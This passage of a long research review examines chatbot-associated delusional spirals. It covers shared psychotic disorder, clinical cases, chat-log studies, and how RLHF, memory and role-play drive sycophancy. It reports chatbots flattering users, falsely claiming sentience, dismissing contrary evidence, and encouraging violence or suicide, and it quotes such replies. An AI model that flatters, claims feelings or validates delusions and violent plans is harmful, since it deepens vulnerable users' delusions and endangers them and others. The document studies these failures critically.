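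The newer cases fit less well with the idea that a healthy recipient simply adopts someone else's delusion. Twelve of the 42 recipients had another psychiatric diagnosis, most often schizophrenia or depression. Arnone and colleagues suggest that contact with the inducer may only have triggered an illness that the recipient would have developed anyway. (They report that 89% of the older recipients had another diagnosis, but the same table counts 54 of those 61 recipients as pure cases of the shared disorder, so the figure is doubtful.)

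If the inducer alone sustains the delusion, separating the pair should cure the recipient. In the newer cases, doctors used separation alone for only 8 of the 42 recipients and gave medication to most of the others. These numbers reflect the doctors' choices, and some of the medicated recipients might have recovered without drugs. But Arnone and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which symptoms sometimes persisted after separation.

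*Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* (Schopfer and Eshmawey, 2022) describes a mother and daughter who had lived in near-total isolation for ten years and believed they were being persecuted. The hospital put them in separate wards and gave them medication and supportive therapy. The mother recovered, but the daughter recovered only partly. *Folie à deux* (Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2005) concludes that most patients need several treatments, and StatPearls warns that separation alone may make the condition worse. Most of this evidence comes from published case reports, which probably overrepresent difficult patients.

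Some pairs become violent. *Folie à deux and homicide* (Guivarch et al., 2018) reviewed 17 articles and found that the victim was usually a family member and that the killer sometimes committed suicide afterward. The main risk factor was a combination of mystical and persecutory delusions, and the killings came after something had destabilized the pair.

The complaint over Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges a similar mix of beliefs, but one resemblance is weak evidence that the same process was at work. Like the samples of known attackers, the review cannot show how often people who share a delusion turn violent. Its finding about destabilized pairs raises the practical question of whether it could be dangerous for chatbot companies to suddenly cut off a deluded user, but the human cases aren't enough to answer it.

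### How far the comparison holds

Isolation is the feature of shared psychotic disorder that most closely matches the chatbot cases. In a human pair, it keeps away people who might contradict the delusion. A chatbot user can lose that correction even while living with family, by taking every doubt to the chatbot instead of to them. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) describe users who withdraw from other people while socializing intensely with the AI. They say this description partly reflects their own clinical framing, so the pattern is not yet established.

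The bond between user and chatbot is a weaker match for shared psychotic disorder. Users do name chatbots and fall in love with them. But in a human pair, according to StatPearls, the recipient may come to accept the delusion because that seems the only way to keep the relationship. A user can disagree with a chatbot without losing it. The pressure to agree is mostly on the chatbot and comes from its training. Unlike a daughter dealing with her mother, a user who dislikes the chatbot's manner can give it new instructions or start a new conversation.

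A chatbot can be either the inducer or the recipient. If the user arrives with a delusion and the chatbot goes along with it, the user is the inducer. In the Gavalas suit, the family alleges that Gemini led. The roles can also switch within a conversation, as in the invented exchange about the porch light, where the man supplied the code and the chatbot the second house.

It can be just as hard to tell who started a delusion shared by two people. Bhutani and Huremovic saw a 47-year-old woman who refused to leave a hospital until security had "secured the perimeter", and whose mother insisted that the room was wired. They could not tell whether the delusion had started with the daughter or the mother. The daughter was more agitated at first, but she grew calmer and took charge of the conversation while her mother became more frightened.

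The comparison with shared psychotic disorder fails in one respect, because a chatbot is not mentally ill. Nielsen and Osler object that casting the chatbot as the inducer attributes psychosis to a machine, and they conclude that the term is more figurative than accurate. Their objection to the diagnosis is sound, but it is weaker if the comparison covers only the messages exchanged, because a chatbot can write what a deluded partner would say without believing any of it.

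A person's common sense limits which delusions they can come to share, and a chatbot may not provide that limit. Lasègue and Falret thought that a delusion had to be fairly believable to pass to a sane person. A language model can continue almost any text, so a bizarre idea that would make a sister laugh or call a doctor may get a fluent and friendly answer.

Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that a "digital folie à deux" may be the closest analogy in existing psychiatric classification, but they doubt that it covers every way a chatbot can affect a belief.

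### How a chatbot might strengthen a delusion

In 2023, before most of the known cases, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, suggested that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, his reasoning was that the conversation seems so real. Few users understand the technology, which also leaves room for paranoid explanations. Østergaard has since heard from many users and relatives, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

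*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the process, which it calls bidirectional belief amplification. Suppose a user suspects that colleagues are excluding him. The chatbot agrees in a confident and sympathetic tone, and he takes this for an independent opinion. His suspicion and his attachment to the chatbot both grow stronger. He then writes a more suspicious message, and the cycle repeats.

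Dohnány and colleagues think anyone could be affected to some degree, but some people are at greater risk. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Socially anxious people may prefer a companion that never rejects them, and then have fewer chances to check their beliefs with other people.

Two members of the team report similar dynamics among patients in British clinics. The team also simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played the user and another played the chatbot, and each side's paranoia predicted the other's. The researchers had instructed some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The simulation shows that the loop can occur in text, but it cannot show whether the loop changes a person's mind. Dohnány and colleagues describe many parts of their proposal as speculative.

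Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and his colleagues looked for patterns in 17 cases from the media. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports three recurring themes:

- a revelation about the nature of reality
- a belief that the AI is sentient or divine
- a romantic or other attachment to it

Morrin says the themes of these delusions are old, but a chatbot answers its user, whereas a radio or satellite never answered the person who feared it. He thinks this feedback could deepen and sustain delusions in a way psychiatrists have not seen before. The patients in these cases had delusions but apparently no hallucinations or disordered thought. However, journalists chose which cases to report, and their stories are weaker evidence of a patient's symptoms than a psychiatric examination.

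Agreement from a chatbot might also change what a person does about a delusion. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) draws on the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers's observation that many patients are completely convinced of a delusion yet still behave as if the ordinary world were real. A chatbot that joins in may make a private belief feel shared. If people act more readily on beliefs they think others share, this could help explain how a conversation leads to a trip to an airport. The idea is still a hypothesis, and attackers who acted on delusions that nobody else held are some evidence against it.

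Nielsen and Osler describe a broader change they call existential drift, in which a user may feel anchored in a world shared with someone else while moving into an increasingly private one. They stress that this drift need not involve delusions or amount to psychosis.

### Is the chatbot a cause or a new subject for delusions?

People had delusions about machines long before computers existed. Nielsen and Osler cite James Tilly Matthews, whose 1810 case history describes a mechanical "air loom" that he believed was influencing him. They also cite an 1885 account of a patient who thought tormentors were putting images into his head with a special machine. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk wrote about patients who felt controlled by an "influencing machine". On this view, delusions about chatbots are the latest form of an old kind of delusion.

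Alexandre Hudon and Emmanuel Stip wrote in 2025 of "a new frontier in psychiatry", but Nielsen and Osler are skeptical that it is new. They borrow Jaspers's distinction between the form of an experience and its content. A person can believe that the neighbors are spying because of schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, and each may need different treatment. Grouping patients because their delusions involve AI could hide such differences. Nielsen and Osler suspect that many of the reported patients had acute and transient psychotic disorder, an existing diagnosis for episodes that start suddenly and often end within weeks.

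This argument is strong against a new diagnosis but weaker against the claim that chatbots do harm, because the air loom, unlike a chatbot, could not reply. Au Yeung and colleagues are undecided about a new diagnosis. They think delusions about technology are old, but a technology that elaborates the delusion is arguably new.

Heavy chatbot use may also be an early symptom of illness rather than a cause. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep less, talk more and feel full of important ideas, and a chatbot is available at any hour. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who thought that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors had already diagnosed psychosis and treated him for six weeks when his parents reported that he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot cannot have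 started his illness, although it could still have made treatment harder.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report from June 2026, takes a similar middle position. The clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors that affected the patient's behavior and engagement with treatment, but not the main cause.

Nielsen and Osler also argue that if chatbots could produce psychosis in healthy people, clinics should be seeing far more cases, given how many people use chatbots. This counts against a large effect, but a rare one could easily go unnoticed. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure is weak evidence for either side, because some of those users would have been ill without ChatGPT and nobody has published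 the rate for similar people who do not use it.

### The Danish patient records

The largest clinical data set comes from Østergaard's group. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the electronic records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They also searched for misspellings such as "ChatGBT". According to PsyPost, the search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

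Chatbot use was judged to have had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. The most common problem was worsened delusions, in 11 patients. Others had suicidal thoughts or worsening eating disorders. Some patients appeared to use chatbots constructively, to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

The study shows that clinicians in an ordinary psychiatric service were recording such problems, which is better evidence than a collection of news stories, but it does not give a rate of harm. The study could count a patient only if chatbot use came up in an appointment and staff wrote it down, so Østergaard is probably right that many cases are missing. The records also miss patients who used chatbots without trouble, because staff had less reason to mention them.

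The number of notes about harmful use rose over time, but the researchers attribute part of the rise to greater awareness among staff and say the study does not prove causation. Everyone in it was already a psychiatric patient, so it provides little evidence about whether a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic. Østergaard still considers the evidence strong enough to warn people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder about chatbot use. A warning can be sensible before anyone has proved the cause, particularly when the patient loses little by following it.

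### The case of Ms. A

Unlike the Danish notes, a single case with complete chat logs can show what the chatbot wrote while the delusion was forming. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case from the University of California, San Francisco. Ms. A was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and a stimulant. She had never been psychotic or manic.

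After 36 hours on call without sleep, she began using GPT-4o for various tasks, including trying to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed online traces of him and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

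Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother. Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Such a rapid onset is unusual for a shared delusion. In the two reviews of human pairs, the shortest association between partners was about two weeks.

Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that the chatbot helped the delusion to form and was more than its subject. The chatbot's messages support this conclusion. The logs also show that she introduced the idea of an AI brother and asked for magical realism, so the chatbot did not press the story on an unwilling user. They cannot show what would have happened if she had used a search engine on those nights instead. Lack of sleep, the stimulant and her self-described tendency to magical thinking could all have contributed. Amandeep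 Jutla, a Columbia University neuropsychiatrist who was not involved, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

Her relapse three months later complicates the comparison with shared psychotic disorder. Her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had gone back to long conversations with ChatGPT. By then it ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". After losing sleep while traveling, she again believed she was in touch with her brother, and also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone.

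Pierre and colleagues say that the delusions in the relapse arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, which supports the view that its role was partly coincidental. However, a first episode may leave a person more vulnerable to a second, so the relapse does not rule out that the chatbot contributed to the first. Pierre prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" to the popular "AI psychosis", according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. His paper proposes two warning signs, which are immersion in a chatbot to the detriment of human company, and deification, or treating the chatbot as a superhuman intelligence.

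Researchers would have to follow many users over time to separate these causes, recording their sleep, drugs and earlier symptoms as well as their chats. Au Yeung and colleagues propose that clinicians start by taking a "technological history" from new patients. It would cover which systems a patient uses, how much of that use is at night, whether the patient will share the transcripts, and how the patient responds to time away from the chatbot. Time away is the nearest equivalent to separating the partners in a folie à deux.

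## What do the chat logs of harmed users show?

Ms. A's doctors could trace her delusion because she had kept her chats. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) collected logs on a larger scale, from 19 people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers looked for patterns in what each side wrote to study delusional spirals, which are long exchanges in which user and chatbot messages reinforce a false belief.

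### The 19 users

Many participants came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people affected by such spirals. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, began by searching Reddit for people with similar stories and asking them to fill in a form, according to WAER (2026), a public radio station. He wrote to about 25 people in the first week. Ten replied, and six described a death or a hospital stay. The group's moderators later put members in touch with researchers and journalists. Other participants had already appeared in widely read news stories.

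People who join a support group or talk to a reporter have usually had a bad experience and already blame the chatbot for at least part of it. The sample can therefore show what severe cases look like, but not how common they are. Moore and colleagues also had no diagnoses or medical records, so they could judge whether a belief was delusional only from what people typed.

The logs range in size from 125 messages to 121,415, which is almost a third of the total. Three people supplied more than half of all the messages. Five participants each supplied only one conversation, perhaps the worst one they had.

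GPT-4o wrote about 81% of the replies for which the logs recorded the model, and GPT-5 wrote about 12%. The researchers could not identify the model for nearly half of the participants. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*, so the study mostly describes a product that people can no longer use. The GPT-5 messages also contained sycophancy and delusional content, but there were too few to compare the two models fairly.

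About half of the logs involve a new pseudoscientific theory, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involve the idea that the AI is sentient. Some logs contain both. Six participants developed rituals, such as a coded greeting to check that "their" chatbot was still the same one. Four believed they had supernatural powers, and three felt watched. One person decided to tell space agencies about a way to see into the future, an idea based on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of some physics. Another began planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing.

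The researchers told the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI that the chatbot usually helps build the user's idea and offers intimate reassurance, with none of the resistance that a friend or therapist would provide (*AI's ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)*, 2026). The logs show this in complete conversations rather than excerpts chosen by a lawyer.

### The 28 codes

The 391,562 messages were too many to read closely, so Moore and colleagues wrote an inventory of 28 codes, each describing one thing a user or chatbot might do in a message. An LLM judge, a language model that labels text against a written rubric, then scored the messages from 0 to 10 on each code that applied to the speaker, with some of the preceding messages as context. A message counted as an instance of a code if its score reached that code's cutoff, which was 7 for some codes and 9 for others. The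 codes fall into five groups.

| Group | Number of codes | One code from the group | A message that fits it | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 5 | Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the user's ideas | "You birthed the age of conscious emergence." | 37.5% |
| Delusional content | 8 | Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." | 21.2% |
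| Relationship | 5 | User expresses friendship with the chatbot | "thank you for being the best mental lab partner a monkey could ask for" | 21.6% |
| Mental health | 2 | User expresses isolation | "I feel like no doctor or anyone is listening to me" | 1.6% |
| Harm | 8 | Chatbot discourages self-harm | "please, please don't sit in that alone" | 0.2% |

Each rate is a share of that speaker's messages, averaged over the 19 participants, so the person with 125 messages counts as much as the person with 121,415.

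Under the rubric, the judge should not apply the codes for delusion and violence to fiction or role-play, and the researchers revised the rubric many times to get this right. The distinction is hard to make because a user can go from writing fiction to believing it during a conversation. One participant began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. With a user like this, a role-play defense such as Google's in the Gavalas case would be hard to assess.

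### How often the chatbots flattered and agreed

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. The most frequent form, at 65% of messages, was positive affirmation (praise, encouragement and reassurance). In 37.5% of messages the chatbot described the user or the user's ideas as having historic, cosmic or spiritual importance, and in 36.3% it restated what the user had just said. (Moore and colleagues call restating the most common sycophantic behavior, but both of the others are more frequent in their table.) The researchers often saw chatbots combine these behaviors by rephrasing an idea, extending it, and telling the user how unusual and important it was.

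The 70% total includes a good deal of ordinary politeness. A chatbot telling a student "you're on the right track" with an essay would count, for example. The study can't show whether 70% is high, because it has no logs from similar people who used chatbots just as heavily and came to no harm. The figure for grand significance is more informative, since chatbots rarely tell people asking about a recipe or a spreadsheet that they have changed history. Even so, nobody has measured how often chatbots say such things to unharmed users who like to discuss philosophy or their own inventions.

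The delusional group is similarly broad. More than 45% of all messages, from users and chatbots together, showed at least one sign of delusion, but the signs include mystical talk about souls or awakening. Under narrower codes, users expressed an impossible or extremely implausible belief in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots endorsed such a belief in 29.4% of theirs. The higher rate for chatbots does not mean that they introduced these beliefs, since a chatbot may repeat a user's idea in reply after reply. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied who influenced whom in *The Dynamics of Delusion* by fitting a model of mutual influence to such logs.

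Chatbots explained away contrary evidence in only 2.7% of their messages, but this can still matter if it happens when the user is starting to doubt. One participant showed the chatbot articles and other people's accounts that contradicted its claims to be sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the participant that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

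The way ChatGPT stores conversations may make the chatbots look more agreeable than they were. When a user edits a message or asks for a different reply, the exported file keeps both versions as separate branches. Moore and colleagues analyzed only one branch, normally the one that was current when the user exported the file. If a user disliked a skeptical reply and generated another, the skeptical one would not be counted.

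### Romance, sentience and long conversations

All 19 users wrote as if the chatbot had feelings or a mind, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed as much itself. All 19 logs also contain messages of romantic interest from the user, although only 15 people sent five or more. (This explains why the paper gives both numbers.)

In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience, as it was on average across all the logs. Romantic messages cluster in the same conversations, so part of each ratio reflects the kind of conversation rather than the effect of the user's latest message. The codes also overlap, since a chatbot's "I love you" counts as both romantic interest and a claim to have feelings.

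Moore and colleagues then asked whether certain messages go along with longer conversations. For each code they fitted this regression to the individual messages:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, 0 if not) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

Because the outcome is a logarithm, e raised to the power β₁ is the ratio of the expected number of remaining messages with the code to the expected number without it, at the same relative point in the conversation. This ratio was more than 2 when either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 1.5 when the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Claims about abilities that the chatbot lacked and talk of grand significance were also associated with longer conversations.

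Because the regression controls for relative position, it shows little more than that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations. Once the fraction completed is fixed, the number of messages remaining depends only on the total length. For example, halfway through a conversation of 200 messages, 100 remain, and halfway through one of 400, 200 remain. The regression does not show that conversations grew longer after a romantic message, let alone that a declaration of love doubles the rest of the conversation.

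That result has several possible explanations. Affection from the chatbot may keep people talking. People who are already attached may write more and draw out affectionate replies. Or the model's safeguards may weaken as the conversation gets longer, making romantic replies more likely. Moore and colleagues say in their abstract that such topics could promote heavy use or result from it, but their conclusion that relational themes "promoted" extremely long conversations is stronger than the regression supports.

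Differences between people could also create the pattern, because the regression compares conversations from different users, not just conversations from the same user. Someone who treats a chatbot as a partner may keep one conversation going for weeks, while someone who uses it to run experiments may open a new one each time. The researchers adjusted their margins of error because many messages came from the same person, but that does not remove these differences. An experiment could separate the explanations by randomly assigning some users to a chatbot that never claims feelings and measuring how long they stay.

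### Replies to violent and suicidal messages

The judge flagged 133 user messages as expressing a wish or plan to hurt someone else. Two of the researchers read all of them and kept 82. They also read the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts and kept 69. They then looked at what the chatbot did within the next three messages.

| What the chatbot did | After violent thoughts (82 messages) | After suicidal thoughts (69 messages) |
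|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Discouraged the act | 16.7% | 56.4% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 33.3% | 9.9% |

The categories can overlap, since a chatbot might sympathize with a user's anger and then argue against acting on it.

A preprint of the paper is inconsistent about how often chatbots encouraged violence. According to one sentence, they encouraged or facilitated it in 17% of cases, but a figure caption lists 33.3% for encouraging it and 16.7% for discouraging it. Moore and colleagues' summary, which accompanies the citation to the version published at the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), lists 33.3% for "encouraged or facilitated" and 16.7% for discouraged. The 17% is most likely the discouragement rate, rounded and attached to the wrong behavior. If so, chatbots encouraged or facilitated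 violence after about 28 of the 82 messages, discouraged it after about 14, and did neither after roughly half.

The category of encouragement includes help with methods and planning, but also messages that contain no instructions. The rubric's example is a message telling the user that they should be angry and want blood. Much of the 33.3% could therefore be justifying a grievance, one of the three ways a chatbot can contribute to a narrative. Moore and colleagues describe a user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people there. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted revenge after that, take it with her beside him. The reply proposes a step before the violence, but it treats the girlfriend's killing as fact and accepts revenge as a possible next step.

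The decimal places make these percentages look much more certain than they are. People checked the users' messages, but only the judge labeled most of the replies, and in a test human raters agreed with it on just three of ten messages it had flagged as facilitating violence. The judge may be more accurate directly after an explicit threat, where the subject is harder to mistake. The 82 messages are also not all separate cases, and only two participants sent five or more violent messages, so one or two conversations could change the rates substantially. According to Futurism, Moore called these exchanges "edge cases" within the group but also called the chatbots' failures to intervene "obviously concerning."

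The contrast with suicide is large enough to take seriously despite the small numbers. Chatbots acknowledged the feelings behind violent and suicidal messages about equally often, but they discouraged suicide more than half the time and violence about one time in six. One possible reason is that developers have trained their models more on suicide, where the warning phrases are well known and there is a standard response, a crisis line. A chatbot that has already agreed that certain people are villains may also treat a threat against them as part of the story rather than as an emergency. The study cannot test this explanation, and because few people sent these messages, the difference may partly reflect who they were.

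Chatbots responded better to suicidal users, but Moore and colleagues found that in over 40% of the suicidal cases the chatbots neither discouraged suicide nor referred the user to help. In about seven cases, they encouraged suicide or helped with it. One participant came to believe that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees therefore had to die. This person died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. Many participants had repeated crises during their chats, so the researchers doubt that giving out a phone number is enough for everyone.

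### How users describe a spiral

Logs record what people typed, but seldom why they believed it or what was happening at home. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who say they went through such a spiral. The interviews began in November 2025 and lasted 60 to 90 minutes each. The participants came from an online community for people who report this experience, so the study has the same selection problem as the chat logs. It also relies on the memories of people who have since decided they were wrong.

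Most spirals in these accounts began with ordinary use. People often turned to a chatbot for work or a creative project, then gradually came to use it for something else. One participant described it as a resource tool that "eventually" turned into "some emotional venting". Others moved into role-play or an intensive collaboration. The complaints over Jonathan Gavalas and James Gates's wife also describe chatbot use that started with everyday tasks.

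The spiral deepened when user and chatbot worked together on something too complex for the user to check. *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), a poster on the same interviews, lists astrophysics, quantum physics, cryptography and metaphysics among the subjects. The chatbot praised the work, and users who could not check it had only the chatbot's word that it was correct. Some came to treat the chatbot as an intellectual authority. One participant said that it "plays on the thing that you strive most", which for this person was discovery, visibility and validation. Several came to think that the system was alive or an emerging consciousness. Some formed a romantic attachment they had not been looking for.

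Relatives noticed, and participants rejected their concerns. Some participants acted on the belief by publicizing the work, contacting strangers or pursuing patents. They also lost sleep and money and damaged their relationships. As with Ms. A, the lost sleep may have contributed to the spiral as well as resulted from it. Later interviews cannot show which came first.

Yang and colleagues report less about how spirals ended. Looking back, one participant said, "I was just wrong." Another had tried to analyze the spiral with help from the same chatbot that had supported the false belief. One took up activities unrelated to technology. Another planned to keep using chatbots because they made work so productive. The interviews cannot show which of these responses protects people from a relapse.

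The interviews also leave out the worst outcomes. Anyone who can sit through an hour-long interview about a past delusion no longer believes it, at least for now. People who are still convinced would not describe their experience as a spiral, and people who have died or are seriously ill cannot take part. The researchers had recruited 15 participants by April 2026, but more interviews of the same kind will not reach these groups.

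## Who drives the escalation, the user or the chatbot?

In the logs of the 19 harmed users, the share of messages endorsing implausible beliefs was about twice as high for chatbots as for users. That difference does not show which one led the other. The way developers build chatbots makes them likely to both repeat and elaborate on a user's ideas. It is harder to show that the replies then change what a user believes. Researchers have tried using mathematical models, an experiment and a statistical analysis of the logs.

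### Training that rewards agreement

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers adjust it with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward often comes from a second model, called a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and can learn their preference for answers that agree with them.

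Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such training makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their idealized version, training reweights every possible reply:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

β measures how strongly training favors high-reward replies. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and agreeing replies always score one point more than correcting ones. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e (about 2.7), and the rate rises to 54%. With β = 2, it rises to 76%. If correcting replies scored one point more instead, training with β = 1 would cut the rate from 30% to 14%.

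The team then tested whether real reward models score agreement or correction higher. They took factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer, and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreeing replies averaged higher scores on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the team generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Correcting replies therefore scored higher on most prompts, but these questions had known answers, and a rater who reads a claim about a neighbor's motives has no known answer to check it against.

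It may also matter who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer the answer that shares it. In spring 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to GPT-4o's training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model not only flattered people but also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but a small trial with users went well and OpenAI released it. The update also included other changes, such as to the use of memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the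 user ratings probably amplified the shift.

### Mirroring and role-play

Training gives a model its general tendencies, and the conversation then adapts them to one user. Dohnány and colleagues describe this adaptation as a kind of role-play, in which the chatbot adjusts its style to what the conversation reveals about the user. A user who writes about omens and hidden signals is likely to get replies in the same vocabulary.

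Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 people to separate how context affects a model's agreement with users from how it affects the model's tendency to reflect their viewpoints. Models reflected a user's viewpoint more strongly only when they could infer it accurately from the context. Agreement also tended to rise with context, and for some models it rose even when the added context was synthetic. A chatbot may therefore become more agreeable during a long exchange without learning anything about the user.

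Role-play can go further than matching a user's style. Developers train chatbots to write as a helpful assistant, but this is only one of many characters a language model can produce. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the internal activity of three open models that separates the assistant from other characters. The researchers had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant character in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of whether AI is self-aware. When the researchers artificially pushed the models further from the assistant character, some invented a human life story and others wrote mystical prose, much like the "awakened" personas in the harmed users' logs.

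In these simulations, the user seems to have been the main cause of the drift. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along the axis. Drift tended to follow messages in which the user disclosed emotional pain or demanded that the model describe its inner experience. A distressed person could therefore draw a chatbot out of its usual character without trying to. But each user message was partly a response to the chatbot, so the chatbot's earlier replies may also have contributed.

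### What a memory system keeps

Many chatbots have a memory system that extracts short statements from each conversation and later puts the relevant ones into the context. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes models more sycophantic. They used language models to write short conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, then asked a model a question on the same point. The model saw either the whole conversation or only the statements that a commercial memory system had extracted from it.

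The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer, as a share of the questions it had answered correctly with no context.

| What the model saw | Moral questions | Science and medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |

Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the extraction step, which tends to keep what the user claimed and drop the assistant's correction. In the invented porch-light exchange, the stored note might be "Neighbor signals in code with porch light", with nothing about the loose bulb. With Mem0, the rate on the moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticized it (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the criticism. This drop offers little protection in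 the cases at issue here, because delusions resist correction.

The conversations in this test were artificial and had at most four messages from each side. Jain and Park, who used real conversations, also found that memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement, including a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases in its own product, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

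### Consistency with earlier replies

When a chatbot endorses a belief, the endorsement stays in the conversation's context. Most texts don't contradict themselves, so a model trained to predict text will usually give a reversal a low probability. This consistency is useful when someone is drafting a contract over several days, but it also means that one bad reply can keep affecting the conversation after the message that prompted it has lost its influence.

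Salmani and Lewis (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that, under sustained pressure from a simulated user, the models' replies kept getting less safe even as the user's messages became milder. This pattern fits the explanation above.

### How a sycophantic chatbot could mislead a rational user

Mirroring, memory and consistency explain what the chatbot writes, but in a delusional spiral the user's belief also has to change. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) show mathematically how this could happen to someone who makes no errors of reasoning. Their imaginary user is a Bayesian, meaning she holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them exactly as much as each new piece of evidence justifies.

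Suppose she wonders whether a vaccine is dangerous. In fact it is safe, but she starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. She states an opinion. If she is 60% sure of danger, she says "dangerous" with a probability of 60%.
2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports truthfully. A sycophantic one makes whatever report best supports her stated opinion, even if it has to invent the evidence.
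4. She updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

A report that points to danger is 1.5 times as likely if the vaccine is dangerous (3/5) as if it is safe (2/5), so by Bayes' rule each such report multiplies her odds of danger by 1.5. If she starts out 50% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she is 60% sure after one such report, 69% after two and 77% after three. A report that points to safety divides the odds by 1.5. She becomes at least 99% sure of danger once she has received 12 more reports of danger than of safety.

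With an impartial chatbot, 60% of the reports a simulated user receives point to safety, and the chance that she ever becomes 99% sure of danger is below 1%. With a chatbot that is always sycophantic, she is equally likely to say "safe" or "dangerous" at first, and the chatbot supports whichever she says. If she says "dangerous", her belief in danger rises to 60%, and she is then more likely to say it again. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, about half of the users wrongly became 99% sure of danger. The rate was higher than with an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

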